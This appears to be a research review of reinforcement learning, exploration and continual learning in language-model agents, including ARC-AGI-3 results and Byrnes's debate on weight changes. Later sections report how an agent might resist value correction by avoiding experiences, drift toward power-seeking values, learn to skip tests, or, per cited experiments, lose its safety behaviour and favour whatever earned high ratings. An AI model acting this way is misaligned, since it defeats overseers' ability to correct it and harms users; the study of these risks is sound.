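Part of the result carried over to Qwen3-4B when it was trained to simplify logic circuits. The original model rarely solved circuits that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 tries. At four increasing levels of difficulty, with 40 circuits each, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits within 16 tries. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required.

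These procedures are new in that the original model almost never produced them, but each one combines steps it already knew. Other experiments show that knowing the steps may not be enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model could do each part of a chained problem separately, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought no improvement until the model had seen worked examples with two parts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports the same obstacle in small models that had mastered every component but never produced a complete solution during training. *OMEGA* (2025) found that accuracy stayed near zero on most mathematics problems that required a new strategy.

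Difficulty explains much of this disagreement. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models of 100 million parameters on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning never increased the share of these problems that the models solved within 128 tries. It did increase the share of longer problems solved, by as much as 42 percent, provided the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range. Yue and colleagues mostly tested kinds of mathematics that pretraining had already included, so their tests were unlikely to show a gain in coverage.

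Agents that use tools may have more room to gain, because a search can return facts that the model could not produce from memory. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested agents on questions that need two searches in sequence, such as the nationality of a film's director. With 64 tries per question, the original agent solved 77 of 100 questions and the GRPO-trained agent solved 81, gaining five and losing one. This is weak evidence of improvement, since six coin flips split at least that unevenly 22 percent of the time. The evidence that GRPO beats imitation is stronger, because an agent trained to copy expert searches on the same training questions solved only 73. The GRPO-trained agent solved nine questions that this agent missed, and missed one that it solved. *KARL* (2026) also reports that reinforcement learning raised a search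 agent's best score at every number of tries.

### How training loses variety

Suppose a model knows two valid methods for solving a problem and uses one in 10 percent of its attempts and the other in 1 percent. In a group of eight attempts, the common method has a 57 percent chance of appearing at least once, and the rare method has an 8 percent chance. Training therefore reinforces the common method much more often, and each time it lowers the probability of everything else, including the rare method. This does no harm on this problem, but the model uses the same parameters for every problem, and the rare method may be the only one that works on another.

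Long training worsens the tradeoff between first-try accuracy and success over many tries. *Understanding Diversity Collapse* reports results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 20 passes through its problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, the model's average first-try score on two benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 tries fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

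Adding randomness does little to improve exploration. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its answers were as varied as the original model's, its coverage improved only slightly. Other common methods reward varied output during training, but *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) criticises them for giving the developer little control over what the model explores.

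A more targeted remedy is to stop training on problems that the model can already solve. The benefit of raising a problem's pass rate, measured by the chance of solving it within $k$ tries, is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

which shrinks quickly as $p$ rises. *Understanding Diversity Collapse* uses this to weight each problem by its number of successes in eight attempts. With the settings in its main experiment, the formula gives a weight of 6 to a problem with no successes, about 2 to one with a single success, and less for two or three. The method skips problems with four or more.

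The table compares this weighting with the method of Zhu and colleagues, which gives successes less weight than failures, and with the same method stopped early. Each cell shows the percentage of problems solved in 1 try and in 256.

| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| Less weight on successes, 20 passes | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
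| The same, stopped after 5 passes | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| Weighting by unsolved problems | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Weighting by unsolved problems kept all of the original model's coverage and lost only a point or two of first-try accuracy. On AIME 2025, plain GRPO lowered the 256-try score to 46.7 percent. The weighted method's ten-point gain over plain GRPO there amounts to only three problems, so the two larger benchmarks are better evidence. When all eight attempts fail, the method penalises all of them, which Xiong and colleagues had found could do significant harm. It helped here, but the evidence comes from only one 7-billion-parameter model.

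Some of the variety may be lost at an earlier stage of training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised its scores on school mathematics with both 1 and 32 tries per problem. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on worked examples, reinforcement learning only made its existing answers more reliable.

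A developer can also bring in solutions from outside. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they found the problems at the limit of what a model could solve, had a stronger model write solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary outcome-reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ideas came from the stronger model, so the method requires one that can supply ideas the trained model lacks.

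### Where pretraining runs out

Relying on pretraining fails when the behaviour a task requires is missing from the model or too rare to be sampled. A small amount of relevant pretraining data can be enough to prevent this. Zhang, Neubig and Yue also varied how much of the pretraining data came from an unfamiliar setting, using only that setting's simplest problems. When the share was zero or 0.1 percent, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to the setting, but at 1 percent it succeeded, even on the hardest problems.

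Mid-training can supply that 1 percent if suitable text exists. It may not exist for a new scientific instrument, a company's private software, or a game whose rules the agent has to work out within one session. Very long tasks are a problem even in familiar domains. Developers can sometimes solve this by giving partial credit, as Sun and colleagues did for programs that their model had never written correctly, but someone has to design the credit. Without suitable text or partial credit, the agent has to explore.

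Novelty bonuses are hard to apply to language models because nearly every text is new, which makes writing more like Swamy's tree than like the lock. Agents that act in an environment are easier to reward for novelty because they return to recognisable files, pages and search results. Zhai and colleagues trained one version of their search agent with a small bonus for finding a set of paragraphs not yet seen in the current batch of attempts. A coding agent could earn a similar bonus for unfamiliar error messages, but if each message includes a timestamp, the agent can keep collecting the bonus by repeating the same failed command.

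## Learning during a task and after deployment

Relabelling, prediction, subgoals and novelty bonuses all change how a developer turns an agent's experience into new parameters. The main alternative is to keep the plain outcome reward and use it to train an agent that learns while it works. A coding agent that reads an error message and stops using the command that caused it has learned from a failure, although its parameters haven't changed. If ordinary training can make agents good at this, developers may not need a training rule that uses unrewarded experience, even if agents need to learn from it.

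### A slow process that trains a fast one

Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes arrangements in which an outer process, which receives true but rare feedback, shapes an inner process that learns quickly from richer signals, some of them misleading. One example is a business that makes billions of decisions and whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. That single bit can't show whether the accountant, the research budget or the choice of city was to blame. A market learns from bankruptcies only because many companies act differently and some survive. Inside a company, managers also watch measures such as daily users, which let them react much sooner. If those measures mislead them for long enough, the company fails.

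A single trained network can contain both processes. Suppose an agent with a memory repeatedly chooses between the left and right arms of a maze, and the reward moves to the other arm every 20 trials. Each arm holds the reward half the time, so an agent without a memory gets it on about 50 percent of trials. An agent that switches arms after two failures in a row gets it on 18 of every 20. Training stores this rule in the network's parameters. The agent then learns from unrewarded trials where the reward is, without any change to its parameters.

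The combination lock shows how this could help when success is otherwise too rare to learn from. Suppose one attempt consists of several tries at the same lock, and the agent receives an outcome reward only if it opens the lock. On a lock with 3 positions and two buttons, an agent that presses at random succeeds within four tries 41 percent of the time, while one that remembers which presses failed always succeeds. GRPO can therefore reinforce remembering. On a lock with 20 positions, an agent pressing at random for 21 tries succeeds in only about one attempt in 50,000, too rarely to learn from, but one that remembers still always succeeds. Training on short locks would be enough if the agent went on to remember failed presses on long ones.

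The earlier definition of learning without reward needs only a small change to cover this. Let $m$ be everything the agent has stored outside its parameters $\theta$, such as notes or the text of the session so far, and let $J_g$ be its success rate at goal $g$. The agent has learned from unrewarded experience $e$ if

$$J_g(\theta,\, m + e) > J_g(\theta,\, m) \quad \text{for some goal } g$$

An agent that fails all day leaves $\theta$ where it was, but $m$ can still grow.

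This weakens the argument that developers must move beyond outcome rewards. Premise 2 may be true of training directly on a hard task, but a developer could use easier tasks to teach the agent how to learn, then leave the hard task to the agent. The outer process still needs successes, and each attempt takes longer because a score now covers a whole session of trial and error. But the developer only has to do this training once, and the agent can use the skill on every later task.

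The inner process can also go wrong. Branwen discusses a DeepMind experiment in which 30 agents learned to play capture the flag in a shooting game. Within each match, an agent learned from points for events such as capturing a flag. Between matches, the researchers replaced agents that tended to lose with altered copies of agents that tended to win. An agent that collected points while its team kept losing would eventually be replaced. Unless somebody keeps measuring its results, an agent deployed in a company has no such check and may rely on a mistaken lesson for a long time.

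### Where an agent can keep a lesson

The context window is the text that a model can take into account at once. It can hold everything the agent has seen in a session, including failed commands, and the agent can use it immediately. But its size is limited. Ord guesses that each attempt at a task of an hour or two takes a million tokens, and at that rate a window of 10 million tokens would hold only ten attempts. When a session outgrows the window, the software around the model must drop or summarise the oldest text, and when the session ends, the agent keeps none of it.

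Notes and memory files outlast the session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read a file of instructions and lessons about a project, along with "skill" files that explain how to do particular jobs. If there are too many notes to read at once, an agent can search them and load the relevant ones. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent for unfamiliar games that keeps files of confirmed rules and useful scripts, as well as rejected hypotheses, which are lessons from failure.

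An agent can also store a lesson as a tool. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write a game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and plan by running it. A program has an advantage over a prose note because a computer can detect when a wrong rule produces a wrong prediction. Some agents also edit the software that runs them. SICA, for example, rewrote parts of its own code in response to test results and improved from 17 to 53 percent on a set of real software repairs.

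The last place to store a lesson is in the model's weights, or parameters. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model by reinforcement learning on sessions with real users and has updated it as often as every five hours. A lesson in the weights takes up no room in the context window and reaches every user. But the developer has to decide which events in a session to reinforce, and a careless update can damage the model's existing abilities. Such frequent retraining is still unusual among leading models.

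Continual learning is lasting change in an agent from what it experiences after deployment. Researchers long regarded its central problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning damages what a model learned before. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that model size and pretraining have made forgetting much less severe. Developers train language models through pretraining, then fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, which would not work if each stage erased the one before. According to the essay, models have more trouble applying a lesson outside the context where they learned it.

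One remedy is to train the model to respond without a text as it would with the text in its context. Training on reflections works similarly. Sakana AI published a faster version in February 2026, in which a separate network converts a document directly into a small set of extra weights for the model. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that none of these methods is likely to be a complete solution, because a model can't fit unlimited notes into its context and a developer can't train it on every session.

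### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, directly tests learning within a session. At each turn the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, stresses that nobody tells the agent the rules or the aim, so it has to work out both by acting. The score compares the number of actions the agent uses on each level with the number people needed when they first saw the game, so careless exploration lowers it. A score of 100 percent means matching the human baseline on every level.

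When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out, the best verified score was 0.51 percent. By July it was 7.78 percent, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Zeng and colleagues report. OpenAI found this surprisingly low for a model that had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributes part of the low score to the official test software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again every turn. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters.

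OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and had the software condense old history instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while it wrote a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official setup. Its weights did not change, so the whole gain came from letting the agent keep what it had worked out.

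In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compared two setups for a newer model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its reasoning between turns, and the software condenses long histories. The table gives percentage scores for different amounts of reasoning per move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup (notes) | Adapted setup (preserved reasoning) |
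|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With its reasoning preserved, the model did equally well at every level of effort. When it had to rely on notes, more reasoning helped a great deal, presumably because it used some of that reasoning to rebuild what it had lost or to write better notes. Across the games, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and became the first model to reach 100 percent, using the adapted setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

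Agents can score well without OpenAI's method of preserving reasoning. Zeng and colleagues reached 99 percent on the public games with Claude models, without changing the models' weights. However, they used a stronger model to rerun games with low scores and kept the better score, and anyone can study the public games in advance. Frieder's agent, which kept its lessons in files, scored 75.56 percent on a contest leaderboard. It used an open model of 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics processor without internet access.

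These scores show that a model with fixed weights can discover unfamiliar rules and an unstated aim from a stream of actions that mostly earn nothing, about as efficiently as a person. The model learns from unrewarded experience during the game without any change to the training rule. The scores are weaker evidence about where this ability came from. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complains that outsiders know little about how the system works, and OpenAI may have trained it on much more than outcome rewards. The results fit the theory that a slow outer process produced a fast learner, but they don't show that outcome rewards alone would have been enough.

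The games also provide little evidence about lasting learning. Each is self-contained, with rules that fit in a page or two of notes. ARC Prize designs the games to require only basic knowledge that people share, so a player never has to master a body of theory. The score doesn't measure whether playing a hundred games makes the next one easier for an agent, or whether the agent would carry anything it learned into a new session. Marcus also expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world, where success is harder to check.

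### Byrnes's argument for changing weights

In March 2026 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that imitation cannot give a model with fixed weights the ability to keep learning. He reserves the term "real" continual learning for what happens when AlphaZero plays a million games against itself or a person spends 20 years in a profession. Both develop new ways of understanding their field, build on them as they learn more, and can discover things nobody has shown them. Byrnes thinks discussions of language models often reduce this to remembering information. In his view, no set of notes could let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert.

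Byrnes's argument starts with a network like DQN learning the Atari game Breakout from scratch, its weights changing over a million steps. Suppose a developer trains a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each of the learner's moves, then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play on. The transformer might imitate any stage of play it saw in training, but Byrnes denies that it would go on to improve far beyond that, as the original learner could. Such improvement would require the transformer's temporary internal activity to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes in another network. A computer with unlimited power could search all possible programs until it found the learner's algorithm, but training a transformer only finds the closest match that a transformer can express.

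Byrnes applies this to language models with a thought experiment. A model is trained on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. The model is then given a linear algebra textbook in its context window and asked hard questions that the book doesn't answer. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. The model processes each new token through a fixed number of layers, and information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. It must therefore build the whole stack of ideas within those layers, and then build it again for the next token. A student who reads the same book changes while reading, so after a few weeks they can understand a sentence about eigenvectors that made no sense to them before.

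Byrnes says the argument doesn't imply that language models are unintelligent or that they can't lead to superintelligence. Byrnes also accepts that a context window can substitute for a small number of weight updates, and expects somebody to eventually invent real continual learning, with a program that changes the weights.

### Whether notes can do the work of weights

The main reply is that a model can write down what it has worked out and then read it. Within one pass, later layers can't send their results back to earlier ones, but the first layer receives the written words on the next pass. After the model has understood matrices, it can write an explanation that suits how it reads, then use that explanation to work on eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations well, and to look for a different one when the first doesn't help. Byrnes answers that the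 textbook already contains good explanations, and that a model that can't understand those in one pass won't understand its own either.

The reply is right about the amount of computation. A model that writes 10,000 tokens makes 10,000 passes, each able to use the results of earlier ones, so the number of layers doesn't limit how long a chain of reasoning can be. Byrnes's remaining objection is that no written explanation could convey a deep new concept compactly enough to make it usable within a single pass. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim, and Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment.

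Results on ARC-AGI-3 partly support both sides. GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for each game, and Marcus quotes a line of it that begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)". This fits the prediction in the reply that a model would write notes for its own use that mean little to anyone else. But GPT-6.2 Astra lost 30 points when it had to work from notes alone, so notes, at least as current models write them, are less useful to the model than the reasoning they came from. The games also require few ideas that build on one another, so they are a weak test of the case where Byrnes expects trouble.

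Ordinary tests of ability can't easily settle this question. A commenter pointed out that models now complete programming tasks that take people eight hours, and argued that they must learn something along the way. Byrnes replied that a person who had read billions of lines of code could do these tasks without learning anything new. The same reply could be made about almost any success, including the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which may have needed only a new arrangement of known ideas. This makes the argument hard to refute, but it also makes it matter less in practice. If recombining existing knowledge is enough to prove long-standing conjectures, an agent could do a great deal of valuable work before its lack of "real" continual learning held it back.

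The argument also applies more narrowly than its conclusion suggests, because it assumes training by imitation, and developers now train leading models by reinforcement learning as well. In a long session, a model that learns from its early mistakes earns more reward, so reinforcement learning can favour the ability to learn. The limit on serial steps applies however the weights were trained, but the claim that a model has nothing to learn this ability from applies only to training by imitation.

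Over a few hours, notes and preserved reasoning can replace weight changes on many tasks, but they probably can't over years, if only because the notes outgrow what a model can read and connect at one time. A developer can combine the two methods by letting agents keep lessons in files for a few months and then training the next model on the useful ones. Byrnes would have no objection, since a program would be changing the weights. But someone must choose the useful lessons, and many will come from sessions that nobody scored. Those sessions have no outcome reward to guide the choice, so a developer who wants the learning to last needs a training rule that uses unrewarded experience.

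## How an agent's own judgement comes to shape its dispositions

When nobody has scored a session, something else has to determine what the agent should learn from it. Suppose a coding agent tries to run a project's tests, the command fails, and the agent finishes the job without running them. It could learn the correct command, or to ask for help when a command fails, or that it can skip the tests. The record of the session is consistent with all three lessons, but each would make the agent behave differently.

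The claim that such learning gives an agent influence over its own dispositions rests on four premises:

1. An unrewarded event teaches an agent only if something specifies the lesson.
2. At scale, the agent's own judgement often specifies it.
3. Training on those lessons moves the agent's dispositions towards what its judgement favours.
4. Judgements about strategy are hard to keep apart from judgements about ends.

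If all four hold, the way an agent judges today helps to determine what it will pursue later.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition, because every update needs a target. Even when an agent trains by predicting its next observation, a developer has chosen that observation as the target. Premise 2 concerns labour. People can't read millions of sessions, so developers leave most of the reading to language models, often the same model that produced the sessions.

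Premise 3 follows from the formula for selecting answers in self-training, applied to a habit over many rounds. Suppose an agent skips the slow tests in a share $x_0$ of its sessions and trains on the sessions it approves of. If it approves a share $a$ of those with the habit and a share $b$ of those without, and learns to match the approved set, then after $n$ rounds

$$\frac{x_n}{1-x_n} = \frac{x_0}{1-x_0}\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^n$$

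Suppose a habit starts in 10 percent of an agent's sessions, and the agent approves 55 percent of sessions with the habit and 50 percent of the rest, perhaps because a session without failed tests reads better. If each round of training uses only approved sessions, the odds of the habit are multiplied by 1.1 per round, so it appears in 22 percent of sessions after 10 rounds and 93 percent after 50. An outside check can reverse this. If sessions with the habit pass a separate inspection only 80 percent as often as the others, and training uses only sessions that pass both checks, the factor falls to 0.88 and the habit gradually disappears.

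The agent in this example influences its own future dispositions without intending to. It may not know that its approvals feed into training, and it may have no view about slow tests.

### Which kinds of learning leave most to the agent

The table orders the kinds of learning by how much the agent's judgement contributes to the lesson, from least to most.

| Kind of learning | What comes from outside | What the agent judges |
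|---|---|---|
| Predicting observations | What actually happened | Nothing, though its actions affect what it sees |
| Relabelling | A record of what the attempt reached | Which goal the attempt satisfied |
| Value estimates | Actual rewards, eventually | How promising each situation is until then |
| Reflection | Error messages, and often a score for the next attempt | Why the attempt failed and what to change |
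| Self-set tasks | A check on the answers | What to practise |
| Editing its own memory or training data | Sometimes a test of the result | What to keep, and how later versions learn |

Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) helps to explain why prediction comes first. Byrnes imagines an AI that, like a brain, runs two learning algorithms, one that updates beliefs from observation and another that updates desires from reward. For example, hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala gives someone a new belief without changing what they want. If they try a new activity and enjoy it, they gain a new desire.

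Prediction therefore partly answers premise 2, because an agent can learn a lot from unrewarded events without judging itself. But it can't learn from prediction alone which result to aim for. In the robot arm experiment, the researchers supplied a picture of the finished task, and in Early Experience, an expert supplied the actions. A language model's knowledge and habits share the same parameters, so training it to predict can change how it acts, as it did in Early Experience.

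The order is rough, because an outside check can matter more than the kind of learning. An agent that sets itself programming tasks and has a computer run its answers is less likely to teach itself something false than an agent whose reflections nobody tests. But the computer checks only the answers, not the agent's choice of tasks. A model that sets and solves a thousand puzzles about security flaws will develop different dispositions from one that does the same with a thousand puzzles about sorting lists.

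### Whether original research changes a researcher's aims

Premise 4 is the most disputed of the four. In late 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Holden Karnofsky, who was writing a series of essays on AI risk, argued about a version of it. Karnofsky summarised the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), and Soares reviewed the summary.

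They discussed a hypothetical training method that Karnofsky had chosen to be as safe as possible. A developer pretrains a model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3, then uses around ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly as a particular alignment researcher, Alice, would. Both agreed that a fully faithful imitation of Alice would be safe, but they disagreed about whether this training would produce one that could also do original research.

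Soares argued that original research contains moments when the researcher has no plan for what to do next. For example, once Alice has worked out what every neuron in a network does, she has to ask what the work was for. At that point, a model that only copies surface patterns might decode the first neuron again or write many words that lead nowhere. A model that gets past such moments must have learned general habits, including stepping back to reconsider its goals, gaining options and removing obstacles. Soares thinks that refocusing a research agenda to fit one's larger goals is hard to separate from revising those goals. Soares used "self-modification" to mean developing new concepts and ways of thinking, as people do during research, rather than rewriting source code.

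The second half of the argument is that a model learns these habits before it learns to avoid obviously dangerous actions in unfamiliar situations. The training text shows people pursuing goals on nearly every page, but their restraint is harder to infer from it. Alice doesn't murder strangers for their money, but neither would a sensible person who secretly wanted to rule the world, so her behaviour fits either motive. An agent also notices when a bad planning habit stops it from making progress, but nothing similar happens when its restraint begins to fail. Soares gave this overall view a probability of about 85 percent.

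Karnofsky found the danger plausible but much less likely than Soares did. He thought a system could do arbitrarily good alignment research while being dumb in many ways and not especially reflective. His understanding of creative work differed from Soares's, and several machine-learning researchers seemed to have understood Soares's intuition and rejected it. He also thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach a model not to do egregiously awful things. Soares said the 85 percent came largely from imagining training runs, in which he proposed ways for the model to go wrong and looked for training data that would have prevented them. He conceded that this was probably a frustrating answer. A later reviewer of the exchange thought neither side had a decisive case, but said that working on alignment had made them reflect a lot on their own values.

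Karnofsky suggested that Soares should reconsider if an AI trained by roughly the methods of the time became the main contributor to a serious alignment paper while still seeming silly in many ways and showing few signs of reconciling its goals, and that he himself should reconsider if AI systems often led work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* yet produced nothing comparable in alignment. Models have since proved long-standing conjectures, including the cycle double cover conjecture, which supports Karnofsky's view that a system can do very original work without its aims changing. But this is a weak test of Soares's view, because a conjecture fixes the aim in advance, and Soares was concerned with the moments when a researcher no longer knows what the aim should be.

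### How values might merge into simpler ones

Premise 4 can hold even if Soares is wrong about research, since it requires only that thinking about strategy sometimes leads to thinking about ends. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) argues that it will. An agent that plans well must sometimes ask whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, so it already has the habit of questioning goals. Whether it will question its highest goals is less certain, but the essay lists several things that could prompt it to. An agent told to be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where it can't be both, and may resolve them by ranking one above the other. It may face situations where people have no settled preferences for it to follow. A new belief can also undermine an old value. For example, the philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that no deep fact separates one's future self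 from other people, and inferred that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to theirs.

*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent may come to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they reinterpreted Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. Utilitarianism is the clearest example among values. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides others.

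Ngo sees a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, which means preserving the values an agent already has. Suppose training leaves an AI with values that include curiosity, a liking for new tools and a tendency to stockpile resources. The AI might simplify these three into one value, gaining power over the world. An AI that values obedience and human morality might instead arrive at doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. The first result would be dangerous and the second perhaps welcome, but Ngo thinks it would be hard to predict or detect which was happening.

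Ngo also gives reasons to doubt that the process would go far. People have a strong urge to systematise their morals but little urge to systematise their taste in food. Large networks have less need to economise than brains do, so early general AI systems may be more conservative than people. Training can also narrow values. For example, an AI that values resources can end up valuing money if money is the only resource in its training environment. These arguments are all theoretical, and Ngo's nearest example in an actual network is grokking, the sudden improvement after a long plateau, which concerns skills rather than values.

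Ngo doesn't think motives divide cleanly into values, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and strategies, which it drops when they stop being useful. In the keys and chests experiment, training turned a means into an end. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested for early signs of the same thing in agents that had to return to their original goal after pursuing a temporary one. The distinction between influence and intention applies here too. Training might simplify a model's values without any choice by the model, or it might build in the model's own conclusions about how to trade off its goals. Ngo also considers a model that reasons about new values in order to have training build them in.

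### Avoiding an experience in order to stay the same

An agent can also influence its future dispositions by choosing what to experience. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because smoking would make him want more, and calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". An AI could do the same if it understood itself well enough to predict how an experience would change it. Its exploration would then also depend on its judgement, because it wouldn't have to seek out everything new.

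An agent that avoids whatever would change its desires helps its developer if those desires are already right, but does harm if they are wrong and need correcting. More generally, a model that understood how it was being trained might act during training in ways that preserve its current values.

Byrnes expects any agent that cares about the distant future to have a strong default of protecting its current desires. Somebody halfway through a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is, because taking it would harm the campaign. But Byrnes doesn't treat this as inevitable. People often welcome changes in what they want as they grow older, and an AI could have other desires that lead it to accept such changes or even seek them out.

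A developer faces a related choice about how far to let rewards change an agent's desires. If rewards change them too much, the desires come to fit the reward function exactly, including its errors. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, an AI could score well by forcing people to approve. If rewards change them too little, the agent keeps whatever desires it happened to form early, defined by concepts that may not fit new situations. An AI that wants "human flourishing" has to apply the phrase to technologies and ways of life that nobody has imagined yet, without the moral instincts that people rely on to do this.

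Byrnes suggests that human compassion may avoid both problems by updating selectively. On this hypothesis, people learn what suffering looks like when others are physically present, then apply what they learned to people far away, without unlearning it when neglecting them brings no penalty. Byrnes offers no method for building this into an AI. The analysis also assumes an AI designed with separate beliefs and desires, unlike current language models.

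### A model that writes its own training data

The experiments so far bear mainly on premises 2 and 3. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) went furthest in letting a model control its own updates. In its method, SEAL, a model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", a list of the passage's implications. The model trains on that list, then answers questions about the passage without seeing the text. Its accuracy is the reward for writing the self-edit. The researchers tried using GRPO and PPO to train the model to write better self-edits, but found both unstable and used success-only training instead.

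The table shows the percentage of questions that a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly. In the last column, the model learned 200 passages in one training run.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
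| The passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the raw passage taught the model almost nothing, so nearly all the improvement came from how the lesson was worded. After two rounds of practice on 50 passages each, the model wrote slightly better lessons for itself than a much larger model wrote for it.

In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model chose the settings for its own training on visual puzzles, such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. Its choices led to a correct answer 20 percent of the time before reinforcement learning and 72.5 percent afterwards. Settings chosen by people reached 100 percent, and the test covered only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

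SEAL shows that a model can learn to write effective lessons for itself, but the researchers supplied the passages and the questions, so a self-edit succeeded only if it taught what they wanted. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including the software around the model, but that both it and SEAL limit self-edits to training data and settings. Because most text comes without questions, Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model write its own while it still has the passage in view. It would then decide both what to learn and what counts as having learned it. In the SEAL experiments, the model also gradually forgot earlier passages as self-edits accumulated.

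### Agents that lose their caution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how an agent's caution changes as it improves itself. They first tested models trained with the Absolute Zero method, in which a model sets itself programming tasks. All of them responded safely to harmful requests less often than before the training. They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps, and safety declined gradually throughout. The self-made tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. A computer-use agent that chose its own curriculum also began carrying out harmful instructions it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

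Memory greatly reduced one coding agent's refusals of harmful requests without any change to its weights. The agent, built on a 480-billion-parameter model, worked through a set of real software repairs for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had learned. It refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4 percent when it had access to its summaries. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

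In the customer-service experiment, an agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, storing its actions and their ratings. It behaved acceptably until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From this external rating, the agent itself inferred a general rule that refunds earn high ratings, and its safety collapsed. In 40 constructed cases from sales, service, medicine and finance, leading models with such memories often repeated whatever had earned good ratings, at the expense of the customer or the company. In one medical case, an agent told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without the memories, none of the models behaved unsafely in these cases.

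Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules helped somewhat. The coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, and unsafe behaviour in the constructed cases fell from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. A short round of safety training after self-training raised one Absolute Zero model's rate of safe responses only slightly, from 59.5 to 62.75 percent.

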